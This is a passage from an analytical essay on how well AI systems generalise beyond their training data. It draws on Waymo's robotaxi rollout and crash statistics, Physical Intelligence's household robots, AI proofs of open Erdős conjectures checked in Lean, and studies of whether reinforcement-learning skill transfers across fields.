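These ratios are very rough, and they don't measure how much experience a machine needs. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* notes that Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in October 2020. It had covered only a tiny fraction of that distance by then, so most of the miles come from a system that could already drive. But the total leaves out test drives with a person at the wheel, and Waymo does not appear to publish how much of its data it uses for training.

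The human figure is no more certain, because nobody knows how many of the 80,000 hours help with driving, and evolution's contribution cannot be measured in hours. Chollet's definition also requires comparing learners at the same level of skill, but new drivers and Waymo's cars reach different levels. Newly licensed drivers crash far more often than experienced ones, while Waymo's cars crash less often than the average driver.

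So the critics are right that the cars have had much more experience than the teenager, even if the teenager's whole life counts as practice. But we can't infer from this comparison how many lessons a machine would need if it started with a background like the teenager's.

### San Diego in eleven months

Waymo began preparing its San Diego service on 3 November 2025. Wessling (2025), in *Waymo is bringing its robotaxis to Las Vegas, San Diego, and Detroit*, reported that Waymo starts each new service by mapping the city, because the cars use the map to track their location. According to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Road Trip Visiting 10+ Cities in 2025* (2025), people drive the cars at first. Then the cars drive themselves while a specialist on board reports anything unusual about the local roads and engineers test the software in a virtual replica of the city.

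Waymo (2025) compares the results with a proven baseline and adjusts the software where local features cause trouble, which it says happens less with every new city. Wessling (2025) reported in *Waymo laying groundwork to bring robotaxis to 4 more cities* that manual driving in Philadelphia began in summer 2025 and that autonomous tests with safety drivers had started by early December.

Waymo admitted passengers gradually in the last stages of its San Diego launch. In the summer of 2026, Waymo (2026) announced driverless rides there for its employees. Members of the public who had signed up began getting access on 2 September. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities with the service by then. According to the October edition of Waymo's *From the road* (2026), the San Diego service opened to everyone on the 14th.

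This is a sensible way to keep passengers safe, but it makes a new city a weak test of out-of-distribution generalisation. In the notation of the key game, Waymo makes the city part of P before anyone buys a ride, rather than relying on a low error under an unfamiliar Q. A purer test would be how well the cars drive on their first day in a city, before any adjustment. Waymo makes a comparison of this kind but does not appear to have published the results.

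### Rehearsing for a tornado

Test drives can't prepare a car for events that happen once in many millions of miles. In February 2026, Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, a simulator for such events that it built by adapting DeepMind's Genie 3. The simulator generates the images a car's cameras would record and the distances its lidar would measure with laser light.

Waymo says engineers can control the simulator in three ways. They can change the car's own actions, for instance to test whether it could safely have gone ahead where it gave way. They can rearrange the road, the traffic lights and the other road users. They can also ask for a scene in words, and Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture and an elephant in the road. Most simulators in the industry are trained only on a company's own driving records, but Genie 3 had already been trained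 on a huge and varied collection of videos, so it gives the car something like the teenager's general background.

The accuracy of the rare scenes is hard to check because the fleet has few or no recordings of such events. Video generators often produce convincing footage that gets the physics wrong, and a simulated tornado that moves furniture unrealistically could teach the car the wrong response. Waymo's announcement gives no measurements of the simulations' accuracy or of how much they improve driving. Engineers also have to think of an event before they can simulate it, and Amodei's remedy for weaknesses in language models has the same limitation.

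### Crashes and blocked junctions

By the autumn of 2026, Waymo ran more than 4,000 cars in 15 American cities, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. It provided over 500,000 paid rides a week, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), and hoped to pass one million a week by the end of the year, according to WLRN's *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets* (2026). Tesla offered driverless rides in at least six cities, all in Texas and Florida, which are listed in dpa-AFX's *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa* (2026).

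In Waymo's own analysis of five metropolitan areas, its cars had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes with serious or fatal injuries were 95% less frequent. There were 55 fewer of them in total, which implies about three, compared with the 58 expected from human drivers.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, independently compared Waymo with human drivers, using about 50 million miles of driving from 2021 to 2024. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, almost the same reduction as in the company's own analysis of more recent data.

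Waymo raises the figure for human drivers to allow for injuries that are never reported to the police. Clubic puts this correction at 32%, and without it the reduction would still be about three quarters. The driving conditions limit the comparison more seriously. It leaves out motorways, the areas covered get practically no snow, and Waymo can't fully allow for differences such as the time of day, Auto.cz reports. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

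Other critics, according to Infobae, object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mainly show that automatic emergency braking works. That matters for generalisation, because a car can brake for an obstacle without understanding an unfamiliar scene.

Results for individual cities are more informative. The June edition of Waymo's *From the road* (2026), the first to include Atlanta, reports that the cars there had 86% fewer crashes with injuries than the human benchmark over 5.4 million miles. They had no serious crashes, compared with 1.2 expected for human drivers, but a human driver with that average would also have none about 30% of the time. In Austin, the IIHS found a crash rate 4% higher than human drivers'. Its data end in 2024, before Waymo offered rides to the public there, so the Austin sample is probably small and the difference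 may be due to chance. It may also reflect how the cars drive in a city before Waymo has adjusted them to it.

Phil Koopman, a specialist in the safety of driverless cars at Carnegie Mellon University, warns in Infobae that summary figures can hide rare cases and embarrassing traffic jams. San Francisco had such a jam in December 2025, when a power cut switched off traffic lights and Waymo cars stopped at junctions. Waymo said its cars can treat a dead light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation, and too many requests had arrived at once. Hardly any of this shows up in crash statistics. Cars that run the same software are likely to hesitate at the same time, whereas one nervous human driver would have blocked only one junction.

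In the autumn of 2025, the Austin school district recorded about twenty occasions on which Waymo cars illegally passed stopped school buses, some of them after Waymo had updated the software to prevent it. This bears on Amodei's claim that companies quickly train known weaknesses away, because Waymo knew about the problem and it was common enough to collect examples of, but the first attempt to fix it did not succeed.

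### Tidying up in strangers' homes

Homes vary more than roads, and nobody maps them for robots in advance. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) tested a robot in homes that were not in its training data. They work at Physical Intelligence, a company that develops AI models for robots. The robot has wheels, four cameras and two arms with simple grippers.

π0.5 is a vision-language-action model, which means that it takes in pictures and a written command and produces movements. It does this in two steps:

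π(a, ℓ′ | o, ℓ) = π(a | o, ℓ′) · π(ℓ′ | o, ℓ).

Here o is the camera pictures and the robot's joint positions, and ℓ is the user's command, such as "clean the bedroom". The model first writes a smaller task ℓ′, such as "pick up the pillow", and then produces a, the next second of movement. The movement depends on the smaller task but not on the original command. A recording of any robot picking something up can therefore help with the second step, and pictures and text from the web can help with the first.

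The researchers had about 400 hours of recordings of this type of robot doing housework in about 100 homes. These made up only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of training. The rest came from stationary robot arms in other homes, various robots in laboratories, and the web. In a second phase, the model also learned from people who had talked a robot through a job step by step.

Black and colleagues tested the robot in three real homes and several mock rooms. They report consistent success at putting away dishes, laundry and other objects in the real homes. For the dishes, the robot got one point for picking up each of four items and another for putting it in the sink, so a score of 50% could mean it had picked up everything and put nothing in the sink. The training data included these tasks, but not these homes or objects.

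A separate test, in two unfamiliar kitchens, required the robot to pick the right one of five objects and put it in the right place. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) gives these success rates:

| Training data | Familiar kinds of object | New kinds of object |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83% | 94% |
| Without web data | 82% | 74% |
| Without laboratory robots | 67% | 49% |
| Without fixed arms in other homes | 57% | 31% |

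The new objects, which included a funnel and safety goggles, only had to go into a drawer, while some of the familiar ones had to go into a sink, so the first row doesn't show that unfamiliar objects are easier. Comparing results within each column is safer. Removing the web data made almost no difference for familiar kinds of object but lowered the score on new ones by 20 points, presumably because the model had learned from the web what a funnel looks like.

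To test how much the number of homes matters, the researchers trained versions of the model on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Each version saw the same number of different examples, so only the variety of locations changed. Average performance in the mock rooms generally improved with more locations. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as a model that had also trained in the mock rooms. Variety had a similar effect on Kang's video models, but this evidence comes from robots handling real objects.

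This makes the comparison with the teenager fairer. The robot's 400 hours of direct practice are only eight times the teenager's 50 hours of driving lessons, and the other data correspond to the teenager's childhood experience. A model trained directly in the mock rooms without those other data did significantly worse. But the robot was not nearly as good at housework as a teenager. It failed to open drawers with unfamiliar handles, its arm sometimes hid the spill it was meant to wipe, and it sometimes opened and closed the same drawer several times.

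### A picture of the next step

A later model from the same company, π0.7, adds a small world model. While the robot works, this network generates pictures of what the scene should look like after the next step, and π0.7 uses them as goals. V-JEPA 2 instead uses its predictions to choose among possible commands. π0.7's pictures show the intended result, but they don't by themselves show whether a particular movement will knock over a glass.

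In the most impressive result, reported by The Decoder, a two-armed industrial robot folded T-shirts successfully in 80% of attempts, although Physical Intelligence had collected no recordings of that robot folding anything. According to the company, experienced operators did about equally well on their first attempts to fold shirts by controlling the robot remotely. This comparison is fairer than most because the model and the operators had both learned about folding before, but neither had practised it on this robot. However, the result covers only one task, and it was measured by the company that sells the model.

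People who build robots do not regard the problem as solved. In August 2026, Wang Xingxing, the founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, told the World Robot Conference that weak generalisation was the biggest bottleneck for robots, according to 文汇报's *李飞飞、杨立昆纷纷入局，AI“下一个必争之地”会诞生人类智能吗？* (2026). He was also presenting Unitree's work on a remedy, which gave him a reason to emphasise the problem, but a robot maker has little to gain from exaggerating its products' limits. LeCun told the BBC, in remarks repeated by tportal, that no robot yet understands the physical world as well as a rat does.

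### Hands for the datacenter

Amodei's geniuses have no bodies and would work through existing equipment and people, so a robot's trouble with drawer handles doesn't refute his account. They could also work in laboratories designed around robots. Physical Intelligence points out that even methods that generalise weakly can succeed in factories and warehouses, where engineers decide in advance which objects the robot will encounter and where.

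The physical gap matters more for how fast the country could work. Suppose that physical work takes up a share p of a research project and that AI does everything else s times as fast as people. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (p + (1 − p) / s).

If the non-physical work goes 100 times faster (s = 100), a project that is half physical work finishes only about twice as fast, and one that is a tenth physical work about nine times as fast. Better robots would help where skilled technicians are scarce, as they would be if 50 million geniuses all wanted them, but they would not make cells grow faster. Robots built for a fixed routine would also be of limited use to a scientist who invents new methods of measurement, because these involve movements that nobody has programmed.

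Directing machines remotely also takes physical knowledge. Black and colleagues tested this by letting GPT-4 choose their robot's smaller tasks from a list of common ones. This worked worse than every other arrangement they tried, including one with no separate choice of smaller tasks. Even a human expert in the same role did slightly worse than π0.5 itself, so part of the skill seems to be knowing what this particular robot can do. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and K2V's success with Gemini suggests that newer language models predict physical events better, but nobody appears to have repeated the robot experiment with a leading model from 2026.

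## Research mathematics and the transfer of trained skill to other work

Mathematics needs no laboratory, so clumsy robots and slow experiments cannot hold AI systems back. It also has open problems, whose solutions cannot be in the training data because nobody has found them. In 2026, AI systems solved several that specialists had worked on for decades. This is the strongest evidence against the view that such systems can handle only what was in their training data.

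### From known answers to open problems

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, maintains FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems. The problems in its hardest part, Tier 4, have known answers, most of them unpublished. GPT-5 Pro, a leading model of 2025, solved six of 48 (13%), according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. In June 2026, Epoch issued a corrected Tier 4 with 43 problems, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version in September and then solved the last problem still unsolved by any AI, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 problems, but to score this high, the model almost certainly solved many that OpenAI had not seen.

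Epoch's newer test uses open problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. He posed many hundreds, some famous and some soon forgotten. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, picked 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. He chose only those whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes how five models tried to prove or disprove each one. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with $300 of computing, 72 hours and no human help. It had to write its proof in Lean, a language that lets software check every step.

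Astra solved two of the 68 (3%). GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra further attempts, often with more money, and its total rose to five:

| Conjecture about | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
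| Infinite graphs that are almost two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| Prime factors of sums | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| Trees in graphs (Erdős–Sós) | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| How many lines a graph can have without containing a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved conjecture.

In the same month, one model scored about 98% on problems with known answers and 3% on open ones. Part of the difference comes from Lean. When an OpenAI model disproved another Erdős conjecture in May, the proof took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the Lean version was so long mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof relied on. A model might therefore find a proof but run out of money before finishing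 the translation into Lean. The open problems are also much harder, since Bloom chose them because people had failed to solve them.

The 3% soon became a poor guide to what AI could do with more resources. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, many from a large OpenAI release that month, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

### A tree in every crowded graph

Astra's proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture is short enough for a reader to see what kind of thinking it took. A graph consists of points and lines that join some pairs of them. The degree of a point is the number of lines that meet at it, and a tree is a connected graph with no closed loops. In the early 1960s, Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured that a graph whose average degree is greater than k − 2 contains every tree with k points.

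For k = 4, there are two trees: a path of four points and a star with three arms. Two separate triangles have an average degree of exactly 2 and contain neither tree, because each triangle has only three points. *The Erdős–Sós Conjecture* (Cummings, 2026) gives the example of a ring of six points with one extra line across it. Its average degree is 14/6, or about 2.3, and it contains both trees.

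If every point had a degree of at least k − 1, the proof would be easy, because one could build the tree point by point and always find an unused neighbour for the next one. An average guarantees much less, because a few points may have most of the lines. Mathematicians had proved the conjecture for many special kinds of tree or graph. Four of them announced a proof for very large trees in the early 1990s but never published it.

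Riordan and Scott (2026), in *A short proof of the Erdős–Sós Conjecture*, give a simplified version of Astra's argument. Put the points of the graph in a random order, v₁ to vₙ, and take a tree T with one point marked as its root. A line from v₁ to a later point vᵢ is "T-jumping" if the points before vᵢ already contain a copy of T with its root at v₁. Let d be the average degree and |T| the number of points in T. The central claim is that, averaged over all orders,

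number of T-jumping lines ≥ d − |T| + 1.

The conjecture follows quickly from removing an end point from a tree with k points and marking the place where it was attached as the root. The remaining tree has k − 1 points, so the average number of jumping lines is at least d − k + 2. If d is greater than k − 2, this average is positive, so some order must contain a jumping line. That line leads from the root to a point outside the copy, and this point serves as the missing end point.

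The proof of the claim works up from smaller trees to larger ones. If T is a single point, every line at v₁ jumps, and v₁ has d lines on average.

Suppose the root of T has only one neighbour. Removing the root leaves a smaller tree A, for which the average is at least d − |T| + 2. Swapping a line's two ends in the order moves the copy of A from v₁ to the line's other end. All orders are equally likely, so on average just as many lines lead from v₁ to a copy of A that ends there. If an order has more than one such line, v₁, the first line and its copy of A make a complete T before the end point of any later line appears. Every such line after the first is therefore T-jumping, so the average for T is at least d − |T| + 1.

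If the root has several neighbours, split T at the root into two trees, A and B. Look for A from the front of the order and for B from the back. Since v₁ has d lines on average, the number that jump in both directions is at least

(d − |A| + 1) + (d − |B| + 1) − d = d − |T| + 1,

because A and B share the root and so |A| + |B| = |T| + 1. For each of these lines, A lies before the end point and B after it, so the two copies can't collide. A reversible reshuffle then brings B forward, so that both copies come before the end point and form T.

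### A new idea or old ones combined?

Mathematicians routinely use every technique in this proof, including random orders, reversible swaps and induction, which is the step from smaller cases to larger ones. Cummings describes proving a stronger statement than the one required as a classic strategy. The new part is the choice of what to count. The rest is short once someone has thought of jumping lines, but nobody had done so in sixty years, and Riordan and Scott call the original argument "very ingenious and surprising".

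The idea is also an abstraction, because the bound d − |T| + 1 depends on the tree's size but not its shape. Earlier work mostly dealt with one family of trees or graphs at a time. By the summer, Reed and Stein had finished a proof for dense graphs without AI. Their proof needed elaborate methods for fitting the tree into the graph piece by piece, and *The Erdős-Sós conjecture in dense graphs* (2026) accepts that Astra's proof has eclipsed the result.

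Good abstractions also work in cases nobody designed them for. Riordan and Scott needed only minor changes to prove a related conjecture about graphs whose lines have directions. Frederickson (2026), in *Erdős-Sós via random cyclic orderings*, credits Astra with proofs of Kalai's conjecture, a long-open generalisation in which one "line" can join three or more points.

Other successes are less novel. The May disproof applied existing mathematical tools to a problem on which they had not been used before, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a small change to existing methods may solve even a famous problem, and that experts need time to tell whether a proof does more than that. They have not yet properly understood Astra's hardest proof, the last one in the table.

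Companies have misjudged the originality of their models' mathematics before. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reported that the model had found existing papers that Bloom had missed. After OpenAI published ten new results in August 2026, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without proper citation.

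### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. If each group answered one problem, the success rate would be about 9%, but this is a rough guess because OpenAI chose which results to publish.

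The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had broken the argument in one and the other two depended on it. The company revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). These 17 are about 2% of the total, but that isn't an error rate, because nobody had checked all the rest.

By late November, about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the rest to be correct or repairable, but some to contain serious errors. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one of the thirty had a proof in Lean.

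Even a correct proof can be hard to understand. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Lean can confirm such a proof, but other mathematicians cannot build on its idea until somebody extracts it, as Riordan and Scott did with Astra's proof.

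### Trying often and checking cheaply

A computer can reject an incorrect Lean proof with very little computation, so failed attempts matter little. If a model has a 2% chance of proving a theorem in one attempt and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Checking the attempts in Lean then identifies any correct proof.

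Without such a check, the same hundred attempts by the same model are much less useful. Suppose a human reviewer accepts every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. On average, the reviewer would accept two correct answers and about five wrong ones, so fewer than a third of the accepted answers would be correct.

Persistence alone does not explain Astra's results, however. The model solved two of the conjectures in all ten attempts it made at them, but solved none of 56 others in 172 attempts. Repetition helps only if the model has some chance of finding the idea.

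Lean also checks only the statement it is given. An earlier AI system worked on an Erdős problem about the "density" of a set of numbers, a word with several technical meanings. It settled the problem under two of those meanings, but the problem remains open under a third. For the 68 conjectures, people had to make sure that each Lean statement matched what Erdős meant.

Much of research has no such check. Software cannot certify that a question is worth asking, that an experiment measures what the researcher thinks it does, or that an explanation is the best one available. Biologists can test their ideas against nature, but the tests are slow and the results are noisy. Historians and social scientists often cannot repeat the events they study.

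Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work, discovering the statement of a crucial lemma (an intermediate result) is often much harder than proving it. Astra discovered such a statement, the claim about jumping lines, but the final goal was fixed, so Astra could find out whether the lemma was useful by trying to finish the proof. A mathematician looking for a new theory has no such test. Because the questions in OpenAI's October problems were so specific, some mathematicians suspect that its unreleased model posed some of them itself, but OpenAI has not responded.

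### Research that went less well

Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested this less checkable kind of work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers in AI. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, ended similarly.

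Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers who have already answered a question may be reluctant to accept a different answer. Still, the division is informative, because an agent can correct its engineering when a program crashes but gets no similar signal from its environment when an experiment fails to answer the question.

Judging by OpenAI's own figures, people also still matter in more closely defined work. In September 2026, the company said it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks OpenAI's agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. A success rate that counts these tasks therefore overstates how well the agents work alone.

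### Two programming students

Ilya Sutskever has an explanation for such gaps that does not depend on checking. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, he asked why models that did so well on difficult tests had so little economic effect. His example was a programmer who asks a model to fix a bug. The model fixes it but introduces a second one. When the programmer points this out, the model fixes the second bug but brings back the first, and the two bugs can alternate for some time.

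Sutskever offered two possible reasons. The first, which he didn't take entirely seriously, was that reinforcement learning makes models too single-minded. The second was the choice of training tasks. Companies have little to choose in the first stage of training, because they use nearly all the text they can get. For reinforcement learning, they have to build each environment, which is a set of tasks with a way to score the attempts. People who want good results on release day take ideas for these environments from the public tests. If models also generalise poorly, they will do well on the tests but worse on other work.

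Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, learns every technique and becomes one of the best in the world. The other practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever expects the second to have the better career, because that student has some quality that did not come from practice. He said today's models are like the first student, but more extreme, because companies collect every contest problem they can find and generate more.

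The mathematics of 2026 is consistent with this comparison. A student with 10,000 hours of practice at proofs might well prove a new theorem and still be a poor judge of experiments. But the Erdős–Sós proof was not in any collection, which makes it harder to dismiss the models' skill as memorised contest answers. The recurring bug in Sutskever's example is also partly a checking problem. If a program has automatic tests for both bugs, a model that runs them will detect when the first one returns.

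### Does practice carry over?

Amodei answered in an interview with Patel in early 2026 by comparing reinforcement learning with the early history of language models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow range of texts and did not generalise well. Broad generalisation began with GPT-2, which learned from a wide range of web pages. He sees reinforcement learning on the same path, from mathematics contests to programming and then to many other kinds of task. On this view, the aim is to train on enough different tasks that the model can manage new ones, rather than to teach every skill separately. Amodei granted that models need far more data than people do, but suggested that their initial training is partly a substitute for evolution, and not only for what a person learns in a lifetime.

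Researchers can test whether skills transfer by training a model in one field and measuring its performance in others. For *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) collected 92,000 problems with checkable answers in six fields: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables. Models improved easily in mathematics, programming and science when trained on problems from other fields. In logic, simulation and tables, they improved substantially only when trained on problems from that field.

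The researchers attribute the difference to the models' earlier training, which contains a great deal of mathematics, code and science but little of the other three. If they are right, reinforcement learning in one field mainly makes it easier for a model to use what it had already learned about another. That is real transfer, but it is weakest where the model has the least background, as is often the case in new research.

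Cheng and colleagues also trained two models on all six fields. On 17 tests, the models did 7.9% and 6.7% better than the best comparable open models. The tests came from the same six fields as the training problems, so this result supports Amodei's case for variety less than it seems to.

Transfer also depends on the training method. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared more than 20 open-weight reasoning models and found that most that had improved at mathematics did not carry the gain over to other fields. They then trained versions of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. Versions trained by reinforcement learning generalised well to other fields, while those trained to imitate written solutions often lost general abilities. Llama's narrow success on the Alice problem also came from imitation, so it is weak evidence about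 what reinforcement learning can do.

Both studies used models far smaller than Astra, and the leading companies do not appear to have published comparable experiments on their own models. The harder problem for Amodei's argument is that software can score proofs and programs but not a choice of research question. Companies can ask experts or another model to judge that choice, which is slower or less reliable, or they can hope that skill carries over from work that software can check. Cheng's six fields all had checkable answers, so his results do not show whether skill carries over to work that software cannot check.
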